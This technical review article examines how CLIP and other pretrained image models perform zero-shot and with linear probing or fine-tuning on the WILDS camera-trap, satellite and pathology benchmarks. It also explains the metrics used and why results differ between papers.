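# How large pretrained models perform on in-the-wild distribution shift benchmarks

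## The benchmarks, the models and the measures

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data people later apply it to. If ecologists train an image classifier on photographs from one set of cameras and then install cameras somewhere else, the light, vegetation and mix of animals change, and the classifier usually makes more mistakes. Researchers call test data in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from other sources.

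Large pretrained models, which are trained on a large general dataset before being applied to a particular task, have raised hopes of a remedy. The best-known example for images is CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that CLIP lost far less accuracy than earlier classifiers when the test pictures changed from ordinary photographs to sketches, paintings and unusual views of the same objects. They also reported weak results on satellite images and slides of lymph nodes. Much of the evidence on how far CLIP's robustness extends to the images that ecologists, geographers and pathologists work with comes from a benchmark called WILDS.

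### The WILDS image datasets

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets, each with a fixed split into training and test data that reflects a shift found in real use. They included a dataset only if a standard model did substantially worse on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data. This excluded, for example, object recognition for self-driving cars across locations, where the drop was small. WILDS can therefore be used to measure how well a model handles shifts known to reduce performance, but not to estimate how often shifts do so.

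Five of the datasets take an image and ask for one label or one number:

| Dataset | Image | What to predict | Training images | OOD test images | What is new in the OOD test set | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photograph | One of 182 classes (species, or "empty") | 129,809 | 42,791 | 48 camera traps absent from training | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 building or land uses | 76,863 | 22,108 | Years 2016–2018, after training on 2002–2013 | Worst-region accuracy |
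| Camelyon17 | Patch of lymph-node tissue | Tumour or no tumour | 302,436 | 85,054 | A hospital absent from training | Accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | 40,612 | 34,432 | 14 experimental batches absent from training | Accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image with 8 channels | An index of household wealth | About 10,000 | About 4,000 | 4 or 5 countries absent from training | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |

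The iWildCam photographs come from camera traps, which are static cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each trap has a fixed background and its own set of animals that appear regularly, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular background. The ID test set contains photographs taken by the training traps on other days. Some labels are wrong because traps shoot in bursts, and some ecologists label every photograph in a burst with the animal's name, even those taken after it has left the frame. These errors limit the score any model can reach.

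FMoW (Functional Map of the World) combines two shifts. The test images were taken later than the training images, and the score depends on the world region where the model does worst. All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in both the training and test sets, though Africa and Oceania contribute the fewest images. No location appears in both sets.

Camelyon17 consists of image patches from ten slides at each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth supplies the OOD validation set, which researchers use to tune their settings. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for the test set because its slides looked the most distinctive. The slides differ between hospitals mainly in how the tissue was stained. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels and is labelled by whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The dataset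 has no ID test set, so ID figures come from held-out patches of the training slides. When Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times and changed only the random seed, OOD test accuracy averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another.

RxRx1 and PovertyMap suit an image-text model less well. In RxRx1, each class is a short piece of RNA used to silence a gene, and its effect on the cells is often too subtle to see. PovertyMap has a number for each of 19,669 African villages instead of classes, and its images include infrared and night-light channels that captioned photographs lack. The other three have classes that are easy to name in words, and *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing collections of pretraining data, includes the OOD test sets of all three in its evaluation suite.

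### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs, which they gathered from the internet with 500,000 search queries. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector that the training code rescales to length one.

Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. Their dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Training minimises the contrastive loss

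$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. Lowering the loss makes matching pairs more similar and the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs less similar. The factor $s$ multiplies the similarities before they become probabilities. Training adjusts $s$ along with the model's other parameters, from a starting value of about 14 up to a cap of 100.

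Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so a model that gave every caption in the batch equal probability would start at a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768. In effect, each batch is a classification problem with 32,768 classes, one example per class, and captions in place of labels. This loss trains the encoders to make the distinctions that captions make, so it does little to teach distinctions that people seldom write down, such as the year a satellite picture was taken.

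CLIP comes in several sizes. The most common versions are ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches. B (base) or L (large) is the size of the network, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. Radford and colleagues also trained ViT-L/14 for one additional epoch, or pass through the data, on images 336 pixels wide, and call this version ViT-L/14@336px.

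### From a class name to a classifier

Zero-shot classification uses this matching of images and text to classify images without training on the task. The user writes a sentence for each class, the text encoder embeds the sentences, and the model predicts the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image embedding.

Suppose that a camera-trap image may show an impala, an ocelot or nothing, and that its cosine similarities to three sentences are as follows (the numbers are invented):

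| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an impala" | 0.27 | 27 | 94.7% |
| "a photo of an ocelot" | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| "a photo of an empty" | 0.22 | 22 | 0.6% |

The probability for impala is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{24}+e^{22})$. Without the factor of 100, the three probabilities would be 34%, 33% and 33%, so the prediction depends on small differences in similarity, which the wording of the prompts can change. "A photo of an empty", for example, is ungrammatical. If "a photo of a forest with no animals" had a similarity of 0.28 to the same image, the same model would predict empty instead of impala.

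A model's zero-shot score depends on the sentences used to describe the classes. On ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues found that putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences for each class added another 3.5 points. For satellite images, they found the sentence "a satellite photo of a {label}." useful. Sentences also help when a name has two meanings, such as "crane", which ImageNet uses for both the machine and the bird. When a dataset has no established set of sentences, *DataComp* borrows them from similar tasks.

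### Training on the task's own images

Linear probing is one of two basic ways to use labelled images from the task. It keeps the image encoder frozen and trains only a new final layer, a grid of weights with one column per class. The zero-shot classifier has the same form, but its columns are the embeddings of its sentences rather than weights learned from labelled images. For an embedding of 512 numbers and the 182 classes of iWildCam, the new layer has 93,184 weights.

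Full fine-tuning updates that final layer together with all the weights of the image encoder, of which a ViT-B/16 has tens of millions. Both procedures usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The text encoder normally stays unchanged. The final layer can start from random values or from the sentence embeddings. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence embeddings when fine-tuning CLIP in the standard way.

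The choice of procedure affects what a score means. Radford and colleagues evaluated CLIP by linear probing, although they acknowledged that full fine-tuning gives higher accuracy on most image datasets. They reasoned that fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide failures in pretraining. A linear probe can only recombine existing features, so a poor result points to the pretraining. It also has few settings to tune, which mattered for a comparison of 66 models on 27 datasets.

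### Accuracy, macro F1 and worst-region accuracy

Plain accuracy, the share of images with the right label, misleads when one class dominates. For example, a set of 100 camera-trap frames might contain 80 empty frames, 15 of impalas and 5 of ocelots. Model A labels every frame "empty". Model B labels all the ocelots and 14 of the impalas correctly, but it labels the other impala "empty" and mislabels 20 of the empty frames, 10 as impala and 10 as ocelot. Model A's accuracy is 80% and Model B's is 79%, even though Model A identifies no animals.

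The F1 score of a class is twice the number of correct predictions for it, divided by the number of frames predicted as that class plus the number that truly belong to it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes, each with equal weight.

| | Accuracy | F1, empty | F1, impala | F1, ocelot | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 79% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

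The useless model's accuracy is one point higher than the other model's, but its macro F1 is less than half as high. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 for iWildCam because the rare species are often the ones conservationists most need to count.

Empty frames make up only about 35% of iWildCam, so accuracy is less misleading there than in the example, but the distortion is still easy to find. The standard baseline of Koh and colleagues is a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Its accuracy falls only from 75.7% on the ID test set to 71.6% on the OOD test set, but its macro F1 falls from 47.0 to 31.0 (papers usually multiply the score by 100). The two measures can also disagree about which method is better. Koh and colleagues tried Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group of training data has the highest loss. Its OOD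 accuracy of 72.7% matched the baseline's to within the noise between runs, but its macro F1 was 23.9, seven points lower.

Macro F1 averages only over the classes present in a split, and it gives a species with a handful of test images the same weight as one with thousands. Part of any difference in macro F1 between two splits therefore comes from which rare species happened to be photographed.

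FMoW's official measure is worst-region accuracy, the accuracy in the region where a model does worst. The baseline of Koh and colleagues, a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet, reaches 53.0% accuracy over the whole OOD test set. It scores 32.3% in Africa, which is therefore its official figure, and between 55.4% and 59.1% in every other region. The shortage of African training images cannot fully explain the gap, because Oceania is also poorly represented and scores highest. On ID test images, which come from the same years as the training data, the model reaches 69.1% in Africa, well above its score in Europe or Asia. Accuracy in Africa falls behind only on the OOD images, which come from later years, and Koh and colleagues suspect that infrastructure changed more in Africa than elsewhere over the period.

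A model can score well OOD because it is robust to distribution shift or because it is more accurate in general. Many papers therefore also compute effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its ID accuracy.

### Why scores from different papers often do not match

OOD figures for iWildCam are not always comparable because papers use different metrics. Goyal and colleagues use macro F1, as does *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025). *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) reports average accuracy, and *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports top-1 accuracy, which is the same measure. Accuracy and macro F1 differ by about 40 points for the WILDS baseline. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports both.

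The choice of split matters too. WILDS has an OOD validation set and an OOD test set, from different sources, and they are not equally hard. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, evaluate on the OOD validation sets of iWildCam and Camelyon17 to save computation, and use accuracy averaged over classes. Koh and colleagues' own baselines show how far apart the splits can be:

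| Dataset and score | ID | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 58.3% | 48.9% | 32.3% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% (validation) | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9% | 19.4% | 29.9% |
| PovertyMap, lower correlation | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

On RxRx1, the OOD validation set is harder than the OOD test set because it contains a larger share of a cell type that is scarce in training. On Camelyon17, the difference between OOD validation and OOD test scores is larger than many of the improvements that papers claim.

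The ID figure needs the same care, since the size of the drop depends on it. For the single FMoW baseline, average accuracy falls by 6.7 points from ID to OOD, and worst-region accuracy falls by 26.0. *Difference Vector Equalization* reports average ID accuracy alongside worst-region OOD accuracy, which would give a drop of 27.4 points. Koh and colleagues prefer a fourth comparison. They retrained the network on the same amount of data, but with later years included, and tested it on the same OOD images. It reached 48.6% in the worst region, so by this measure the shift lowers accuracy by 16.3 points. The other 9.7 points of the worst-region drop arise because the OOD images are harder, even for a model trained on images from their period.

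Sometimes the data differ as well. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* describes an FMoW training set of over 340,000 images from 45 countries, with 17 other countries held out for testing. The official version has 76,863 training images and splits the data by year, with every region in both the training and test sets. Either the description is mistaken or the experiments used other data, and the paper's FMoW scores cannot be compared with official ones until it is clear which. An older iWildCam release also had a different ID split, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a less regular relation between ID and OOD scores on that release.

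Papers also differ in how they pick the final model. Koh and colleagues tune their settings on the OOD validation set, while Goyal and colleagues tune on ID data only and keep the OOD data for the final evaluation. Tuning on OOD data tends to raise OOD scores, as Koh and colleagues confirmed on Camelyon17.

Differences in image resolution are easier to overlook. The WILDS baseline for iWildCam takes images 448 pixels wide, whereas most CLIP models take 224 and ViT-L/14@336px takes 336. An animal that spans a tenth of the frame is about 45 pixels wide at 448 and 22 at 224, which is less than one and a half patches wide in a ViT-B/16. If ViT-L/14@336px does better than ViT-L/14 on iWildCam, the gain may come largely from the higher resolution.

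## Zero-shot tests on camera-trap, satellite and microscope images

CLIP classifies ordinary photographs well with no training on the task, but its zero-shot scores on WILDS are very low. The ViT-B/16 version labels 68.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but its macro F1 is about 10 on the OOD test set of iWildCam, which contains camera-trap images. It labels roughly one in five or six FMoW satellite images correctly, and it does no better than chance on Camelyon17's microscope images.

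Most of these scores come from papers about fine-tuning, which tested the original model as a baseline. Goyal and colleagues tested ViT-B/16. Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the smaller ViT-B/32 in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 on four WILDS datasets in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. The ImageNet row below uses the figures for OpenAI's models from *Add table with results in README and overall clarify it* (Ilharco Magalhães, 2023), a revision of the guide to OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and evaluates CLIP-type models.

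| Dataset, split and metric | ViT-B/32, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Goyal and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Chi and colleagues | ViT-L/14, Chi and colleagues | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 63.2% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 75.5% | 0.1% |
| iWildCam ID, macro F1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | – | – | below 1.1 |
| iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 1.0 (doubtful) | below 1.1 |
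| iWildCam OOD, accuracy | – | – | 14.9% | 28.7% | 0.5% |
| FMoW ID, accuracy | 16.3% | 20.4% | – | – | 1.6% |
| FMoW OOD, accuracy | 17.8% | – | 16.3% | 21.1% | 1.6% |
| FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy | – | 18.7% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 1.6% |
| Camelyon17 OOD, accuracy | – | – | 50.1% | 64.2% | 50% |
| PovertyMap OOD, lower correlation | – | – | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0 |

CLIP clearly beats random guessing except on Camelyon17 with ViT-B/16, and Vogt-Lowell and colleagues take this as a sign that it has some usable understanding of the classes. But random guessing is a weak baseline. If about 35% of iWildCam's OOD test frames are empty, as in the dataset overall, labelling every frame "empty" would be more accurate than either CLIP model.

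The distinction between ID and OOD matters little for a zero-shot model, because it has trained on neither set. ViT-B/32's score rises from 4.1 ID to 6.6 OOD on iWildCam and from 16.3% to 17.8% on FMoW, and ViT-B/16's rises from 8.7 to 11.0 on iWildCam. These small rises reflect which images and species happen to be in each split. They don't show robustness in any useful sense, because the models score poorly on both sets. On ImageNet, by contrast, ViT-B/16 averages 58.7% on five shifted test sets, according to Goyal and colleagues, about ten points below its score on the original test set.

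For PovertyMap, Chi and colleagues adapted CLIP to regression and gave it three of the eight image channels. The ViT-B/16 model's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with household wealth across all villages, but only 0.27 within the urban or rural group, whichever was lower. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from distinguishing urban from rural areas.

### Why the papers disagree about the same model

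Goyal and colleagues report a worst-region accuracy of 18.7% for ViT-B/16 on FMoW, while Chi and colleagues report 14.5%. Both groups used OpenAI's weights. A mix-up of metrics cannot explain the difference, because a model's worst-region accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy, and the average that Chi and colleagues report is 16.3%, which is below 18.7%. So the two groups must have obtained different predictions for the same images.

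Text prompts and image processing may also affect the results. Goyal and colleagues took their sentence templates from the original CLIP work, while Chi and colleagues list their own prompts and followed the official WILDS code to prepare the data. Neither paper reports the effect of each choice separately. Together they seem to matter about as much as model size. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' ViT-B/32 has a higher average accuracy on FMoW than Chi and colleagues' ViT-B/16, although it is the weaker model on ImageNet.

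*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 that match those of Goyal and colleagues to the first decimal on both datasets. Several other rows of the same table come from earlier work, so the match is best not counted as a second measurement. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) cites OpenCLIP for ViT-B/32 scores of 7.45% on iWildCam and 12.96% on FMoW, but does not name the metric. The scores would fit macro F1 and worst-region accuracy, but that is a guess.

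Chi and colleagues report a macro F1 of 1.0, on a scale of 0 to 100, and an accuracy of 28.7% for ViT-L/14 on iWildCam. A macro F1 that low is possible. A model that labelled every frame "empty" would have an F1 of about 52 for that class and zero for the rest, which averages to about 0.5 across a hundred classes. But the smaller model has a macro F1 of 9.7 at half the accuracy, and the systems Chi and colleagues list that use frozen ViT-L/14 features score between 46 and 49. The 1.0 seems more likely to be missing a digit than to show a real collapse in performance, so it should not count as evidence about model size.

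Despite these disagreements, all the zero-shot results in the table for iWildCam and FMoW are far below the WILDS baselines. The highest macro F1 on iWildCam is 11.0, compared with a baseline of 31.0, and the highest worst-region accuracy on FMoW is 18.7%, compared with 32.3%.

### Larger and newer models

Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about seven points. On WILDS, Chi and colleagues report that the same change raises accuracy by 14 points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam and by five points on FMoW overall, but lowers it by about one point in FMoW's worst region.

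Model size appears to help most on Camelyon17. ViT-L/14 scores 64.2%, within one standard deviation of the WILDS baseline's 70.3% average over its training runs, which is notable for a model that never trained on the task. But the result is poor by current standards, since adapted systems built on the same frozen encoder reach 96%. A two-class score can also vary widely with the wording of the two class prompts, so a single pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

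Since 2021, better pretraining data have raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet without any change in architecture. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gets 75.5%, and a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of image-text pairs from the web, gets 79.2%, according to Ilharco Magalhães. A copy of the OpenCLIP documentation on Mintlify lists higher scores for later models, with 84.4% for a ViT-H that uses images 378 pixels wide and was trained on DFN-5B, another filtered web collection, and 83.1% for the largest version of SigLIP, a family of image-text models from Google.

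The same documentation gives average scores over 38 datasets, 70.8% for the DFN-5B model and 69.2% for SigLIP. The 38 include iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW, but the average gives almost no information about performance on them. A model that gained 30 points on each of the three and nothing elsewhere would raise its average by only 2.4 points. OpenCLIP also publishes a file with separate scores for each dataset, where a particular model's results can be checked.

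Fine-tuning research has been slow to move to newer models. In 2026, Morelli and colleagues still reported iWildCam and FMoW results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 2021. ImageNet scores are not enough to tell whether SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP, or other recent models close the gap on WILDS, since accuracy on FMoW's worst region did not improve between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

*WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognizing wildlife in new places, compares CLIP with Long-CLIP, a later version trained further on long, detailed captions. On the two test sets of Terra Incognita, an older camera-trap collection, CLIP scores 39.1% and 34.7%, and Long-CLIP scores 42.4% and 37.6%.

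### Image features or label text

A zero-shot classifier can fail because the image encoder does not represent the differences between classes, or because the sentences describing the classes do not capture those differences. The zero-shot score alone does not show which is the cause. A linear probe helps because it uses the same image features without the sentences. Goyal and colleagues report the scores needed for this comparison on ViT-B/16. PatchCamelyon, in the last row, is a collection of lymph-node patches separate from Camelyon17 but also labelled as tumour or no tumour.

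| Dataset and metric | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gap that the probe closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 68.3% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 89% |
| iWildCam ID, macro F1 | 8.7 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 91% |
| iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 84% |
| FMoW ID, accuracy | 20.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% | 58% |
| FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy | 18.7% | 30.5% | 39.2% | 58% |
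| PatchCamelyon, accuracy | 56.5% | 82.6% | 89.1% | 80% |

On iWildCam, training a new final layer on CLIP's frozen features gives a macro F1 on ID images five times the zero-shot score, so CLIP mostly lacks a good final layer there. On FMoW, a new final layer trained on the whole training set still scores 20 points below full fine-tuning on ID images, so the features themselves seem to lack much of the information needed to distinguish land uses.

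A linear probe needs little training data to beat zero-shot CLIP. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained probes on frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 features, using random fractions of each training set. With 3% of FMoW, about 2,300 images, OOD accuracy rose from the zero-shot 17.8% to 30.8%. With 3% of iWildCam, about 3,900 images, OOD macro F1 rose from 6.6 to 15.9. They chose learning rates by OOD score, which inflates the probes' scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain gains this large. The pattern is similar on Terra Incognita, where a small network trained on CLIP features in *CATALOG* (2024) gets 77.6% and 71.9% on the two test sets, about twice the zero-shot scores in *WildIng*. The two papers may not have used the same size of CLIP, though.

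The comparison somewhat overstates how much of the zero-shot model's low score is due to the sentences. A probe trained on labelled images also learns how common each class is and which backgrounds go with which animals, and a sentence such as "a photo of an ocelot" contains neither kind of information. Part of the jump from 8.7 to 44.5 therefore comes from knowledge about this particular set of cameras, and some of that knowledge is useless at a new site. This may be why the probe beats the zero-shot model by only 20 points of macro F1 on OOD images, compared with 36 on ID images.

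A zero-shot score can also be expressed as the number of labelled images a classifier needs to match it. Radford and colleagues found that, on average over their datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a linear classifier trained on the same features with four labelled images per class. They had expected it to do worse than a classifier trained on one image per class. The equivalent number is below four on PatchCamelyon, where Goyal and colleagues report 56.5% for the zero-shot model, 60.4% for a probe trained on four images per class and 67.0% for one trained on 32.

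### Explanations for the weak scores

Researchers most often explain such results by saying that the web contains few images of the relevant kind. Miller and colleagues found that linear probes on CLIP gained extra robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, but not on FMoW. They suggest that CLIP's training images may have included far more pictures relevant to CIFAR-10 than to satellite images, but they did not test this by counting images or changing the training data. The FMoW rows above are consistent with this explanation, because the probe does not come close to full fine-tuning, as one would expect if the features were learned from few satellite images.

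A shortage of similar training images is a weaker explanation for CLIP's results on camera traps and tissue. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO, a method that trains on images without captions or labels. Their DINO model trained on ImageNet, which is hundreds of times smaller than CLIP's training set and consists mostly of ordinary photographs. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture and a few thousand labelled images, it beat CLIP on both the ID and OOD images of iWildCam and Camelyon17. So a model can learn features that suit these tasks without training on many similar images. What CLIP learns from captions may be part of the problem, along with the images it trains on.

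Class names are a plausible cause of the part of the gap that a probe closes, but there is no direct evidence for this yet. FMoW's 62 classes include "impoverished settlement", which is unlikely to occur in many captions, and "hospital", which captions would mostly attach to ground-level photographs. iWildCam has "empty", which names no object. A direct test would keep the images and weights fixed and change only the names, for example from a formal species name to an everyday one. Each score in the first table comes from a single set of names.

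Terra Incognita gives some indirect evidence on the effect of class names. It consists of camera-trap photographs, as iWildCam does, but CLIP does much better on it, with accuracy of 35% to 39% against 14.9% for ViT-B/16. Terra Incognita also has far fewer classes, which makes classification easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to names that captions use more often.

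The unusual appearance of the images may also explain the weak zero-shot results. Satellite images show the world from above, and many camera traps photograph in infrared at night. On iWildCam, however, a probe on frozen features does nearly as well as full fine-tuning, and it should have done badly if the image encoder could not handle infrared. This suggests that infrared is not the main cause for camera traps, although a macro F1 over all frames could still hide a weakness at night. For FMoW, the overhead view remains a plausible cause, but the scores cannot separate its effect from that of a shortage of satellite images in pretraining, because both would make the features worse.

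Animals that appear small in the frame may lower zero-shot scores on iWildCam more than infrared images do. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into four times as many patches as ViT-B/32, and its macro F1 on iWildCam's ID images is about double (8.7 against 4.1), while its ImageNet accuracy is only five points higher. The two iWildCam scores come from different papers, so prompts could account for some of the difference.

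### How much the wording of prompts matters

Better prompts gained CLIP nearly five points on ImageNet. For WILDS, the closest evidence comes from Chi and colleagues, who looked for templates that spread the classes apart. They measured how crowded the classes are with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}=\sum_{i\neq j} e^{-2\,\lVert T_i-T_j\rVert^2}$$

where $T_i$ is the text embedding for class $i$. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is two minus twice the cosine similarity. Two classes with a similarity of 0.9 therefore contribute $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67, for each ordering of the pair, while two with a similarity of 0.5 contribute only 0.14. A lower total means better-separated classes.

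Their procedure computes this total for each template and starts with the one with the lowest. It then goes through the others in order and adds a template to the average only if that lowers the total further. It uses no images or labels. Compared with averaging all the templates, it raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 33.6 to 35.2 and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 40.1% to 40.9%.

Those gains come from a system that had also trained on labelled images and adjusted the text embeddings. Training can make up for poor wording. On ImageNet, for example, Goyal and colleagues got the same accuracy whether they fine-tuned with one template or 80. Wording could therefore well change a pure zero-shot score by more than one or two points. Two papers report FMoW scores four points apart for the same weights, which suggests an effect of a few points if wording is the cause. It would take a much bigger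 effect to raise ViT-B/16's score on iWildCam's OOD images from 11 to the 31 that a linear probe reaches.

In a two-class task, wording can matter far more, because a constant bias toward one sentence is enough to ruin the score. In an invented example, tumour patches have a similarity of 0.26 to the sentence for healthy tissue and 0.25 to the sentence for a tumour, while healthy patches have 0.27 and 0.23. The model labels every patch healthy and is right half the time, yet adding 0.02 to every patch's similarity to the tumour sentence would make all the predictions correct. ViT-B/16's 50.1% on Camelyon17 might come from a bias like this or from a real absence of signal, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. A measure that ignores the threshold would distinguish them, such as the probability that a random tumour patch has a higher tumour score than a random healthy patch.

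CLIP's classification accuracy does not predict how well it detects images that belong to none of the listed classes, such as a species missing from the label set. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this on WILDS images, using CLIP both zero-shot and after training on a few labelled examples. On iWildCam, the training improved classification considerably, but the zero-shot methods were better at detecting unlisted classes. On FMoW, detection stayed close to the baseline.

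## Comparing many models: how accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

To judge whether a model handles new cameras or new hospitals unusually well, we need to compare its zero-shot scores with the scores of ordinary models of similar quality. Miller and colleagues looked for that baseline by training many models on the same tasks and comparing their ID and OOD scores.

### Fitting the line

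The study trained 592 models on FMoW, 461 on Camelyon17, 197 on iWildCam and 1,895 on CIFAR-10. The models ranged from random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which work directly on the pixels, to large convolutional networks. The study tested each model on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images and plotted it as one point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis.

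Before fitting a line, they rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 69% into 0.5, 84% into 1 and 93% into 1.5, so the step from 84% to 93% takes up as much room on the chart as the step from 50% to 69%. The fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD score}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID score}) + b$$

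A straight line on ordinary axes could predict an accuracy above 100%, but a line on probit axes cannot. Probit axes also improve the fit, as measured by R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. R² is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the ID score doesn't help predict the OOD score. For ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, R² rises from 0.98 on ordinary axes to almost 1 on probit axes.

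Even among models on the same line, the number of points lost depends partly on how accurate the model is in general. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a line for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 using the logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which gives almost the same result as the probit. On their line, a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet gets 57% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 13 points, while a model with 90% gets 82%, a loss of 8.

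Miller and colleagues found that most changes to training moved a model along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On FMoW, they varied a network's depth and training settings, tested it after each of 70 epochs, and trained on subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images. R² stayed above 0.99 for average OOD accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. They also derived such a line from a simple Gaussian model of the data.

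### Results on FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17

On FMoW, the line relating ID to OOD accuracy has an R² of 0.984 over 162 models. Networks that start from ImageNet weights have higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch, but they stay on the same line. Linear probes on CLIP also fall close to it. Someone choosing a model for next year's satellite images could therefore take the one with the highest ID accuracy. Pretraining improves OOD accuracy here about as much as any other change that raises ID accuracy by the same amount. The CLIP evidence is limited to linear probes on two models from 2021, with no full fine-tuning.

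On iWildCam, the relation between ID and OOD scores depends on how training starts. The 66 networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights follow one line (R² = 0.881), and the 63 trained from scratch follow another (R² = 0.536). Much of the scatter around these lines may be measurement noise. Many species have ten or fewer test images, which makes macro F1 uncertain, and the error bars of nearly all the models reach their line. Miller and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lay above the line for those trained without it, but the networks with the best ID and OOD scores used no weight decay.

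The line also depends on what the ID test set measures. The older release of iWildCam split the training cameras' photographs at random, so frames from one burst could appear in both the training set and the ID test set. Fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores on that release, but their OOD scores varied widely. Models can score well on such a test set by memorizing training images, so their ID scores are poor predictors of accuracy on new cameras.

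ImageNet pretraining changes the relation on iWildCam but not on FMoW, and Miller and colleagues conjecture that viewpoint may explain the difference. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, while a camera trap has a fixed view, so pretraining may make a network less sensitive to angle, which would help at a new camera. This would help less on FMoW, where all the satellite images show the ground from overhead. They also list lighting, pose and background as possible explanations. The viewpoint idea could be tested by pretraining networks on photographs from a narrow range of angles and seeing whether the two iWildCam lines move closer together.

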